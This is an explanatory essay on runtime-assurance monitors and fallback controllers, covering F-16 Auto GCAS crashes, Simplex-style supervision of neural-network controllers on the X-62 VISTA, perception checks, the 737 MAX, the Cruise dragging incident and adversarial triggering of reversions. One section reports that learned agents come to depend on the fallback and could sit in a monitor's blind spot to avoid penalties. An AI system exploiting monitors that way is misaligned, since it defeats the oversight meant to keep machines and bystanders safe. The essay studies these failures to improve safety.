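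The laboratory also states that ground collisions account for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Together, these figures imply that the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. But the 98% is an estimate, not a measured success rate, and the laboratory does not explain how it reached that number. Measuring the real rate would also require counting the times an equipped aircraft was about to hit the ground and the system failed to save it. A list of saves lacks this denominator, the same fault Mapes found in the study that had held the program back.

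Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at the laboratory, said that Auto GCAS had "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" for the Air Force's Block 40 and 50 aircraft. The two fatal crashes described below do not disprove his claim, though readers could easily mistake either one for a failure of the system.

### Michigan, December 2020

On the night of 8 December 2020, an F-16C of the Wisconsin Air National Guard crashed in the Hiawatha National Forest in Michigan, killing the pilot. The U.S. Air Force investigation board found that the aircraft had no ground collision avoidance system. Some F-16s of the older Block 30 model had one by then.

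The board did not explain why. Many older F-16s, flown mostly by the Guard and Reserve, had analog flight computers with no software to update. Engineers had to develop new circuit boards for them, according to Air Force Magazine. Lockheed Martin expected the system to reach the Guard's Block 30 aircraft in 2020.

The aircraft did have an older warning function, which compares the aircraft's height above ground with the height it would lose in a 4 g pull-up, plus a margin. It alerts the pilot by sight and sound but can't fly the aircraft. It depends on a radar altimeter in the belly, which can't measure height properly when the aircraft is steeply banked or diving. The board found that the aircraft was outside the altimeter's working range throughout the dive, so the pilot would have received no warning from this function or from a separate low-altitude alert that used the same altimeter.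 A third alert used air pressure instead, but the pilot had to set its height by hand, and the board could not determine the setting.

Navigation trouble had begun soon after takeoff. The GPS receiver was not tracking any satellites, and the pilot decided to realign the inertial navigation system in flight, which requires switching it off first. The F-16's full technical manuals warn against attempting this without GPS, but the short checklist in the cockpit did not include the warning.

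Realignment removed the horizon and the direction of flight from the head-up display, although other instruments still showed the aircraft's pitch and bank. The pilot told the wingman that there would be another attempt. It was a dark, moonless night, both aircraft were entering cloud, and the pilot was wearing night-vision goggles, which narrow the field of view. After losing sight of the wingman, the pilot entered a steepening right turn and dive, and hit the ground at more than 600 knots, 12 seconds after the last radio call.

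The board concluded that the cause was the pilot's failure to recover from spatial disorientation. It named the degraded GPS and the pilot's fixation on a minor fault as contributing factors. The aircraft had no automatic recovery system, so the board did not find that the loss of navigation data had disabled one.

The board did not consider whether Auto GCAS would have saved this pilot, but there is reason to doubt it. The system relies on GPS and a terrain map, and also uses the inertial system. The GPS receiver had no satellites, and the board could establish only that the inertial system was either off or still realigning. If Auto GCAS had been aboard and had lost its data, the fault that helped disorient the pilot would also have disabled the protection against disorientation. A monitor that shares sensors with the primary controller can fail at the same time as the controller.

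### Nevada, April 2018

On 4 April 2018, an F-16CM of the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team, crashed during a practice in Nevada, killing the pilot. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* attributes the crash to a blackout. The pilot had flown upside down for about 22 seconds, which pushed blood toward his head. His body responded by slowing his heart and widening his blood vessels. He then pulled into a descending half-loop that reached 8.56 g, which drained blood from his head faster than his body could adjust. Recordings showed he had completed the maneuver at least 29 times before.

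The recorder gives the timing almost to the second:

- At 10:29:04, the pilot stopped making deliberate control inputs. The aircraft was about 3,510 feet above the ground, pointing 68 degrees down and falling at 38,500 feet per minute.
- At 10:29:09, he pulled back on the stick as he began to come round, 406 feet above the ground.
- At 10:29:10, the aircraft hit the ground.

According to the board, no safe recovery was possible below 2,300 feet at that dive angle. The aircraft was falling at about 640 feet per second, so it passed that height a little under two seconds after the pilot lost consciousness. An officer assigned to watch for danger from the ground called "4, recover" just as the aircraft hit.

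This seems to be exactly the accident that Auto GCAS exists to prevent. But neither the board nor the official summary, Air Combat Command's *F-16CM THUNDERBIRD ACCIDENT INVESTIGATION RELEASED*, mentions a ground collision avoidance system, so they don't show whether the aircraft had one, whether it was switched on, or whether it acted. The crash therefore can't count as a failure of Auto GCAS, or as proof that the pilot died because the system was missing or off. By the board's figures, even an observer who called to the pilot at the instant he blacked out would have had less than two seconds, and the pilot would have been unconscious.

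### From aircraft to weapons

When a danger is two seconds away, a stop has to be automatic. Auto GCAS shows that engineers can build an automatic stop that works and that fighter pilots will accept. But it overrides a human, whereas automatic reversion in an autonomous weapon would override software. When the F-16's pull-up ends, control returns to a pilot who can think about what happened, talk to an instructor and fly home. A weapon built the same way would return control to the software that had caused the stop. The F-16's record is therefore good evidence for letting a machine begin a stop, but hardly any evidence for letting it decide when the stop ends.

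The danger in an F-16 is also physical and measurable. The aircraft's height, speed and angle can be measured, the ground is mapped, and engineers could test the complete system by repeatedly diving at the ground. There is no comparable map showing which trucks are civilian. Even with such a well-defined danger, the Michigan aircraft's older warning system could not measure the distance to the ground in a steep dive.

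The F-16 can also nearly always reach safety by climbing. The main exception is when a pull-up could cause a collision with another aircraft. For those cases, the Air Force Research Laboratory developed a second system with nine possible maneuvers, which must coordinate an escape with the other aircraft by radio. The combined system did well in flight tests in 2017, but according to the laboratory it still needed a suitable data link before it could enter service. Covering one more kind of danger raised the number of maneuvers from one to nine and made the fallback depend on communications. A weapon over a battlefield faces many more kinds of danger, and some of them have no response that is nearly always safe.

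The order of the three requirements may be the hardest part to apply to autonomous weapons. Auto GCAS can put non-interference ahead of preventing collisions because the pilot who would be annoyed by a false alarm is also the person most likely to die from a missed detection. With an autonomous weapon, a false alarm disadvantages the side that launched the weapon, while a missed detection may kill people who had no say in how the designers ranked the two requirements.

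## Does a fallback keep a learned controller safe?

A fallback may protect a neural network less well than it protects an F-16 pilot, even though the proof behind the switching rule holds for any pilot or controller. Auto GCAS had a simple fallback maneuver that engineers could test thousands of times, but a learned controller may operate where no such maneuver is known, for instance among a dozen aircraft crossing paths. A learned controller can also adapt to the fallback during training and come to rely on it.

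### A fallback that nobody has verified

Verifying the fallback controller is often the hardest part of building a Simplex system, and engineers have no standard way to do it for machines with complicated dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the requirement. Their monitor keeps a complete plan in reserve, a list of commands that it has already checked. Each decision has four steps:

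1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a plan that begins with that command and ends with one the machine can safely repeat forever, such as standing still.
3. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan breaks no limit, it replaces the one in reserve.
4. The machine carries out the first command of whichever plan is now in reserve, and the monitor crosses that command off.

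Suppose the vehicle from the earlier example, which can brake at 1 m/s², is 60 meters from the wall and moving toward it at 9.5 m/s. The fallback controller proposes to hold that speed for half a second and then brake to a stop, covering 49.9 meters in total. The monitor accepts this plan. Half a second later, the fallback controller malfunctions and proposes a plan that never brakes. The monitor rejects it and follows the rest of the old plan, and the vehicle stops about 10 meters from the wall.

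The proof is also by induction. The plan in reserve is safe at the start, the monitor only replaces it with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after its first command. Safety therefore holds even if the fallback controller is wrong, slow or broken, as long as engineers supply a safe first plan, an accurate model of the machine and a correct monitor. A monitor that rejected every new plan would be safe but useless. A second theorem addresses this by showing that the primary controller stays in charge throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available and the fallback controller and monitor always find it.

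Mehmood and colleagues tried the method on simulated F-16s that started evenly spaced around a circle and flew toward its center at 807 feet per second. The primary controller was an ordinary autopilot that steered each aircraft straight across, so they would have collided. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks that compressed ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers intended it for encounters between two aircraft, and the networks sometimes failed with more than two. The monitor required 1,500 feet between aircraft.

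| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks without the monitor | Closest approach, with a checked plan in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Two aircraft collided | 1,500.5 feet |

The four aircraft were safe with or without the monitor, but the networks alone sent them on wide detours, while with the monitor they flew nearly straight. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, the longer journal version by Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues, adds a seven-aircraft case in which aircraft came within 277 feet of each other under the networks alone. With the monitor there were no collisions, whether the required separation was 1,500, 1,000 or 500 feet. The requirement could be changed by editing one number in the monitor, without the retraining that the networks would have needed.

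These simulations show that a monitor can make an unreliable neural network safe as a *fallback*. They provide less evidence about learned primary controllers, because the primary controller here was a simple autopilot. The monitor also predicted the aircraft's motion with the same F-16 model used to simulate the aircraft, so its predictions had no modeling error.

Computing time could also be a problem. On a laptop, the simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds. The system made a decision every two seconds. If a check finished late, the aircraft would safely continue with the reserve plan, but the primary controller's plans would seldom be used. Faster code or several processors would help.

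A fallback for a whole group can also keep it safe but prevent it from completing its task. Sheikhi and colleagues simulated robots that had to swap places across a circle. When the monitor rejected a plan, every robot reverted to the reserve plan, even if only two were in danger. With 13 or more robots, none reached its destination, because the group kept backing away and trying again. The researchers then had the monitor revert one robot at a time until the mix of proposed and reserve plans passed the check. The share of robots that arrived rose from 8% to 99% with 12 robots, and from zero to 59% with 16.

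For a fast-moving swarm of aircraft, Sheikhi and colleagues suggest a backup plan in which all the aircraft fly in circles that don't intersect "to allow time for human intervention". This automatic fallback supports a human decision rather than replacing it.

### Blending the commands

Switching fully to the fallback controller can be a nuisance near a safety limit. If an aircraft has a good reason to fly just above a minimum altitude, a switching monitor would pull it up, give control back, and pull it up again. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guardrails that mixes the two controllers' commands instead. It needs a safety function, a fallback maneuver and a blending factor.

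The safety function h(x) plays the same role as the functions φ that define the constraint set. When there are several limits, h is the smallest of the φ values, so it measures the margin to the nearest limit. As in the simulation method described earlier, the system simulates the fallback maneuver to a known safe region, and it records the lowest value of h along the way. This value, h_I(x), is the smallest margin the system would have if the fallback took over now.

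The blending factor λ turns that room into a share of control:

λ = e^(−β · max(0, h_I))

command sent = (1 − λ) × primary command + λ × fallback command

The constant β sets how sharply control shifts. With β = 1, the fallback has 5% of the control when h_I is 3, half when h_I is about 0.7, and all of it when h_I is zero. Suppose the pilot asks for a roll of 40 degrees per second toward a forbidden area and the fallback asks for 20 degrees per second away from it. At λ = 0.5 the aircraft still rolls toward the area at 10 degrees per second, and at λ = 0.9 it rolls away at 14 degrees per second.

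The safety proof relies on the fallback controller having full control at the edge of the safe set, where λ is exactly 1. By definition, that controller keeps the aircraft inside the set. But the theorem also assumes that a small change in the aircraft's state produces a correspondingly small change in the primary controller's command. Most neural networks that output a continuous steering command meet this condition, though a large network may meet it only in a weak sense. A learned agent that jumps between a few fixed maneuvers might not meet it.

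The fallback maneuver was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary at a constant height. A level turn banked at 60 degrees subjects the pilot to 2 g, and one at 75 degrees to about 3.9 g.

### Fourteen tests on a modified F-16

The team tested Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for flight control experiments. The tests covered 14 scenarios in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. In these flights, Guardrails supervised only a human pilot, who was told to try to break the limits. An AI pilot can also fly VISTA, and the paper presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both human and AI pilots.

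| Limit | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the aircraft and pilot | 0.2 to 4 g | Measured load briefly exceeded the limit by fractions of a g |
| Altitude | 18,700 to 22,700 feet | Stayed within the limits, with some bobbing near them |
| Boundary of the permitted airspace | A straight line on the map | Turned parallel to the line and flew along it |

In the boundary test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew alongside, and for about 25 seconds the pilot kept commanding sharp rolls toward the forbidden side. The blending factor stayed close to 1, so the aircraft hardly responded. In the altitude test, the factor never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. Other tests combined the limits. In a ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to exceed the boundary, altitude floor and load limit, and the aircraft never crossed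 the boundary or the floor.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, but this counts completed test scenarios, and the load figures show that not every measurement stayed within its limit. To keep the design simple, the team capped the load that the system could *command* and did not compute a safe set for the load that the aircraft would experience. The real aircraft responded less smoothly than the model predicted and overshot the limit. An overshoot of half a g is harmless at 4 g, and a wider margin would have prevented it. The same mismatch would matter more for a limit that can't safely be exceeded.

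Other shortcomings came from tuning. Guardrails began to intervene well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor, and when the pilot pushed against the floor, the aircraft oscillated as control shifted back and forth. The team decided against giving the fallback a larger share of control, which would have reduced the oscillation but left the pilot with less authority.

In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, a danger that none of the limits covered. The pilot could notice and deal with this, but a neural network might not have learned to. The model treated the aircraft as a point and left out wind and the equation for airspeed. The researchers propose adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wing meets the air.

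A pilot deliberately trying to break the limits is a reasonable stand-in for a bad learned controller, and arguably a harsher test than a well-trained controller would be. But a human can change commands only so fast, and this pilot was told which limits to attack. The closest test with a learned controller was in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) let a related safety filter override a neural network as it flew a model of VISTA, built from flight-test data, toward another aircraft.

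### What protected the aircraft in the AI dogfights

Learned controllers have flown the real VISTA in the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program of DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA (2023) reported that four teams flew different AI algorithms on the aircraft, with a safety pilot aboard to take over if anything went wrong. The program went on to stage dogfights (close-range mock combat) against a human-piloted F-16. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), VISTA made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Two pilots in its cockpit monitored the systems and switched between AI agents, but never had to take over. Officials would not say how often the AI won.

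Kohler (2024) gives the Air Force's own account in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The teams began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. The safety pilots could disengage the AI independently of its software and did not need to during the dogfights. But a pilot who waited until the last second to see whether the AI would turn away would probably have been too late.

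The aircraft had other protections besides the pilots. Breaking Defense (2024) reports, from a DARPA video, that the team wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot, and that VISTA never violated human norms for safe flight. VISTA also has an automatic system of "safety trips", which dates from the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, one of ACE's safety pilots, called the experience "disconcerting" because at first the situation still seems to be getting worse.

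This is runtime assurance under another name. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes the trips as acting like "a second switching RTA" (run time assurance). The paper plans a hypothetical test in which a neural network would fly in formation with a piloted aircraft. A filter would adjust the network's commands, the trips would back up the filter, and a safety pilot would be "the last line of safety". The trips confine an experiment to part of what the aircraft can do, so the pilot has room to recover it. The plan also ruled out night flights and bad weather, and required the safety pilot to take control if any other aircraft came near.

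The trips are also latched, so once they disconnect the experimental controller, it does not regain control just because the aircraft is steady again. The best-known flights of learned combat controllers therefore relied on an automatic stop followed by human control, not on automatic reversion alone.

The ACE flights show how much re-verification runtime assurance can save. Over the 21 flights, the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, sometimes within a day, while the core system of trips stayed the same.

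The flights are weaker evidence that a fallback rescues a learned controller that has gone wrong. If the pilots never had to take over, the trips may never have fired in the dogfights, and Kohler doesn't report how many times they fired. There is a list of aircraft that Auto GCAS pulled out of dives, but no comparable list for ACE. Twenty-one flights without a takeover are also too few to show that takeovers would be rare. Even if we treat the flights as independent trials of one system, we can be 95% confident only that the pilot would have to take over on fewer than about one flight in seven. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same system.

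The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) describes tests of missile-evasion software, again with test pilots aboard who can disengage the AI. The Air Force intends to use the dogfight tests to develop its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside piloted fighters. It expects to field more than a thousand of them in the next decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Their designers can copy the 200 limits, but they will need a replacement for the last step of a safety trip, in which the safety pilot takes control.

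### Agents that learn to rely on the fallback

A learned controller that trains with a fallback switched on may never learn to be safe without it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its network to collect more reward. If a fallback catches every mistake, the agent loses no reward for making them. The effect is even stronger in the simplest setup, because the training data pair the agent's unsafe command with the good result of the fallback's command.

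*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) measured this by training 880 agents in simulation, ten for each of 88 setups. Each agent had to balance a pendulum or dock one spacecraft with another in two or three dimensions. The ten agents in a setup differed only in their random seed. The researchers tested each agent 100 times with the fallback on and with it off. In some setups, the agent received a small penalty whenever it triggered the fallback. The table gives the docking results for PPO, a common learning algorithm, with a monitor that simulates the fallback maneuver.

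| Task | Penalty for triggering the fallback | Success with the fallback on | Success with it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Agents sometimes became dependent on the fallback, partly by chance, since among agents trained identically but with different random seeds, some became dependent and others did not. None of the pendulum agents trained in these two ways became dependent. But when the researchers rewrote the training data so that the agent appeared to have chosen the fallback's command itself, PPO agents kept the pendulum within its limits for the full ten seconds with the fallback on and for only about three seconds, on average, without it.

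An agent can depend on the fallback even if its success rate barely changes without it. When the fallback used a precomputed safe set instead of simulation, agents trained without the penalty docked in two dimensions almost as often with the fallback off (83%) as with it on (85%). But with it off, they broke a safety limit in 155 of the 230 steps of an average run, and with it on, they triggered it in 242 of 349 steps. Agents trained with the penalty triggered it about once in a run of 710 steps.

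Dependence removes a second layer of protection, although the safety proof still holds however badly the primary controller performs. If the primary controller is usually safe by itself, an accident requires it to make a mistake while the monitor is failing, but if it breaks limits two-thirds of the time, almost any monitor failure is enough to cause an accident. A dependent agent would also be very hard to combine with a human halt, because an operator can't review 242 stops in one docking.

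Hamilton and colleagues found that penalizing the agent for triggering the monitor made it less likely to depend on the fallback, though it didn't always prevent dependence. The most reliable method in their tests used no fallback during training and penalized the agent for breaking a limit. That is fine in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but not for a machine that learns in the real world. The penalty for triggering the monitor may also have a drawback that these experiments could not reveal, because their monitor always knew the true state. If a monitor has a blind spot, the agent can avoid the penalty by staying there, so it has as much reason to do that as to avoid danger.

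### Keeping flight software apart from mission software

A fallback cannot help if the program it supervises can crash the computer that both run on. To deal with this in the pendulum and rover mentioned earlier, which are among the few published cases of a fallback supervising a neural network on real hardware, Nesti and colleagues divided one chip into two isolated virtual computers. One ran the neural network on ordinary Linux, and the other ran the monitor and the fallback controller. Only the second could send commands to the motors.

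The rover drove down a 20-meter laboratory corridor. As it approached an obstacle, the monitor capped its speed at 1.5 and then 1 meter per second, and finally stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. The researchers also simulated an attacker who had broken into the network's half of the chip and doubled its speed commands. The rover wove from side to side but reached the end of the corridor without a collision, because the attacker could not change the speed caps in the other half. A human operator had to acknowledge a full stop before the network could drive again, so this design also combines an automatic stop with a human release.

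The hardware did not quite match the theory. On the pendulum, the monitor checked the rod's current state, although the proof requires checking the predicted next state. The researchers accepted this because their safe set was cautious and the problem never arose in their tests. A complete control cycle, including the network's output, took up to 3.98 milliseconds, and the deadline was 4 milliseconds. On the rover, they used smaller side distances than a cautious design would use, because larger ones would have caused constant false alarms in a corridor two meters wide.

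VISTA similarly separates its experimental controllers from its safety trips. This division also suits uncrewed combat aircraft. The Aviationist describes a concept in which such a drone taxies, takes off, patrols along preset waypoints, returns and lands by itself, but releases weapons only after it has been given a task. The description doesn't show that separate, isolated programs do these jobs. If they do, the Air Force could update the tactics often without changing the software that keeps the aircraft in the air, just as ACE left its trips unchanged.

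The division protects the aircraft from its mission software, but it does not protect anyone from the mission.

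## What does the proof leave out?

Each premise of the proof behind the switching rule can fail in practice, as the table shows.

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The model is accurate | The machine has changed since engineers measured it, for instance because of worn brakes, ice or a heavier load. |
| The sensor readings are true | A sensor breaks, something blocks its view, or software misinterprets a good signal. |
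| The limits are right | Engineers leave out a danger, such as VISTA's loss of airspeed, or choose a number that suits the test site but not the place of use. |
| There is enough time | The computer misses a deadline, or the danger first appears inside the stopping distance. |
| The fallback works | The fallback depends on the part that has failed, or its maneuver does harm in the circumstances. |

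Engineers can often find errors in the model by testing, for instance by braking the vehicle on ice and measuring how far it slides. Sensing errors are harder to find, because the monitor has nothing to check its sensor readings against unless engineers have given it another source of data.

### Checking learned perception

A monitor applies its rule to a description of the surroundings, which other software assembles from sensor readings, so it can calculate correctly and still brake too late if the description is wrong. Suppose the vehicle from the earlier examples is moving at 9.5 m/s, 50 meters from a stalled truck and 90 meters from a wall, and the neural network that detects obstacles has missed the truck. The monitor compares the 45.1 meters that the vehicle needs to stop with the 90 meters to the wall, and lets the vehicle drive on. By the time the monitor brakes for the wall, the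 vehicle is far too close to the truck to stop.

Zheng and colleagues point out that perception errors carry over into such descriptions. Some verified properties also can't be monitored directly, because they depend on physical conditions the machine can't observe. They recommend that perception software report "unknown" when its operating conditions do not hold, so that the monitor can act on the uncertainty instead of a guess.

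Another safeguard is to check the learned perception with something simple enough to verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier design called Perception Simplex. A neural network drives the car, while a separate safety layer detects obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, but does not try to recognize them.

The lidar software is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. This limits how fast the vehicle can safely travel. If k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 meters, the software is certain to detect a half-meter obstacle from 40 meters away, so a vehicle that brakes at 1 m/s² can be sure of stopping for it only at speeds up to about 8.9 m/s. If the network misses a dangerous obstacle that the lidar has found, the safety layer brakes the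 vehicle to a stop.

Perception Simplex also brakes for some harmless obstacles, such as a car parked in the next lane, because its safety layer can't detect lanes. The neural network can, but safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using output that nobody can verify. Synergistic Simplex relaxes this rule for functions, such as lane detection, that neither feed into the obstacle detector nor use its output. The safety layer still can't use output from an earlier processing step that feeds the detector, because one fault there could make the detector and the safety layer that checks it fail together.

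Bansal and colleagues ran each design ten times in a driving simulator. To imitate a network that had missed an obstacle, they replayed commands the network had given on an empty road.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

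When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, none of the designs completed the route, because a run ended once the car braked to a stop. The full design also lets the safety layer pass the obstacle's location to the driving software, which can then plan a way around it. In a separate simulator, the car reached its destination in 29 of 39 runs with this feature.

The guarantee assumes working sensors and brakes, and obstacles that stand still or move away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian crossing the road. The independence is also limited, because in the main tests a single neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. If both detections fail, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than Perception Simplex. For example, if each fault has a 50% chance of passing from one component to the next, the car fails 75% of the time with no safety layer, 50% with Perception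 Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex.

Lidar can confirm that an object exists, but not what it is. That is enough for a car that must not hit anything. An autonomous weapon also has to tell a military truck from a farm truck, and distance measurements cannot check whether it has done so correctly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) acted on false readings from one sensor. MCAS automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold. It worked on a principle similar to that of a Simplex system, though it was not one, because the pilots were in charge but a sensor reading could trigger an automatic maneuver. Auto GCAS takes over when pilots are about to hit the ground, whereas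 in these crashes MCAS intervened when nothing was wrong with the flying, and its correction put the aircraft in danger.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, the safety analysis had classed MCAS as non-hazardous, and Boeing had used single sensors for other non-hazardous functions without trouble. Relying on a single sensor is reasonable only if a false trigger does little harm.

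The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had assumed pilots could deal with any malfunction, although most did not know that MCAS existed. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), lists two safety issues besides the single sensor. MCAS could reset and repeat its command, so a persistent false reading could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. MCAS also had too much authority over the tail surface that sets the aircraft's pitch. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports an international panel's finding that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function during certification.

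AVweb's *737 MAX* lists the required changes, which make MCAS use both sensors, limit its nose-down commands and standardize an alert that the sensors disagree. Comparing two sensors can show that one is faulty, but not which one. This is enough for MCAS, because it can stay inactive when they disagree and the pilots can fly without it. A fallback that has to stop a vehicle before a wall can't stay inactive. It must either brake whenever one sensor reports danger, which causes more false alarms, or use a third sensor to outvote the faulty one.

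### San Francisco, October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) published an analysis that it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. It reconstructs what the software did:

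1. To work out where the car had been hit, the collision software looked up the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. The pedestrian was so close that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software recorded a side impact.
2. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop. After a side impact, its program was to move to the outermost lane and stop there.
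3. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the position.
4. The car moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact, having stood still for about a twentieth of a second. It reached 7.7 mph.
5. The pedestrian's body resisted the motion, and one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The software treated this as a vehicle malfunction and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the impact.

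Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The parts worked as designed, but the software had the wrong impact location and the wrong map label. Its response was dangerous with a person under the car. Earlier, the software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the other car that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with its own route.

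The pull-over was supposed to bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) notes that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest risk. The second automatic stop, which engineers had designed for a different problem, limited the harm done by the first. Without it, Koopman adds, the car might have dragged the pedestrian as far as 100 feet.

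Cruise's remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their override before moving again. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

This is the strongest case so far for a human halt. Braking had to be automatic, because the pedestrian landed in the car's lane less than a second before the impact. Once the car had stopped, though, waiting a few seconds for a person would have done little more than block a lane. The staff might still have misjudged the situation, but they had a video of the collision, and one of them reported seeing the pedestrian on the hood.

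Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that used the software. It said the updated version would have kept the car stationary, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

### False alarms when danger is rare

Designers can reduce missed detections by making the monitor more sensitive, but if danger is rare, nearly all the extra alarms are false. Suppose a monitor checks a machine once a second for a million seconds, or about 12 days, and one check in 10,000 involves danger. The monitor detects 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe checks. The table compares this monitor with two alternatives.

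| Monitor | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Switches that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Less sensitive setting, with 90% detection and 0.1% false alarms | 90 | 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Two independent sensors at the original setting, switching only if both report danger | 98 | 2 | 100 | 49% |

With the original setting, 99 in 100 switches are false alarms, although the monitor classifies 99% of all checks correctly. The less sensitive setting removes most of the false alarms but misses ten times as many dangers. Adding a second sensor works much better, provided that the two sensors fail independently. If fog makes both report a false danger in even one check in a thousand, false alarms return to about 1,000.

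How many false alarms are tolerable depends on how much time each one takes up. If the machine reverts automatically for two seconds each time, the original setting would interrupt it for less than six hours in 12 days. If every switch starts a human halt and the review takes five minutes, one person would need 35 days of continuous work to review the stops from those 12 days. With two independent sensors, the reviews would take under 17 hours. A designer can therefore use a far more sensitive monitor if the machine recovers by itself than if every stop waits for a person. The F-16's designers had the same problem with brief automatic stops, and made Auto GCAS act late because pilots would not tolerate false alarms.

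### When an opponent wants the machine to revert

These calculations assume that errors happen by chance, but an opponent can cause them deliberately and choose when. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves when a monitor can still evaluate its switching condition even though some of its measurements may have been corrupted. The paper is about mobile phone networks, but much of its reasoning is general.

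If an opponent can control any q of the measurements and the others contain no noise, the monitor's switching condition is reliable only if the safety-relevant quantity can still be worked out after any 2q measurements are removed. Three thermometers in one tank meet this requirement for q = 1, because any one of them is enough to give the temperature. If one is wrong, it can be identified because the other two agree. With only two thermometers, there is no way to tell which is right when they disagree. When the requirement isn't met, better software doesn't help, because a safe situation and a dangerous one can produce identical readings. Given those readings, the monitor must either interrupt the safe case or miss the dangerous one.

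The monitor only needs enough information to tell which side of the safety boundary the machine is on. If measurements that the opponent can't influence are enough to determine this, corrupting the others makes no difference. But Al-Eryani also found that an opponent who can push the real system to the switching threshold still controls the switch, even if every reading is accurate and the monitor works perfectly.

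A needless reversion to the fallback controller is a nuisance in most machines, but in a weapon it may be what the enemy wants. Suppose a drone abandons its mission and flies home whenever it can't establish its position. This protects people near the target, but it also lets an opponent protect the target by disrupting navigation, without shooting anything down. A more cautious monitor is easier to trigger, which gives the side that launched the weapon a reason to make the monitor less sensitive or switch it off. Bystanders bear much of the added risk.

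An opponent can provoke human halts too. A person might recognize the interference and let the weapon continue, but only if communications still work, and the same interference may have cut them.

One disturbance can also make a whole fleet revert together. Suppose that each of 100 drones reverts by chance on 1% of its missions. If these events are independent, the chance that ten or more revert on the same mission is less than one in ten million. But they are not independent if the drones share software, thresholds and a source of navigation data. A disturbance that makes one drone revert may then make all 100 revert, and the chance of this is the chance of the disturbance. The 950 recalled Cruise vehicles also shared a defect, although it would not necessarily have caused accidents at the same moment.

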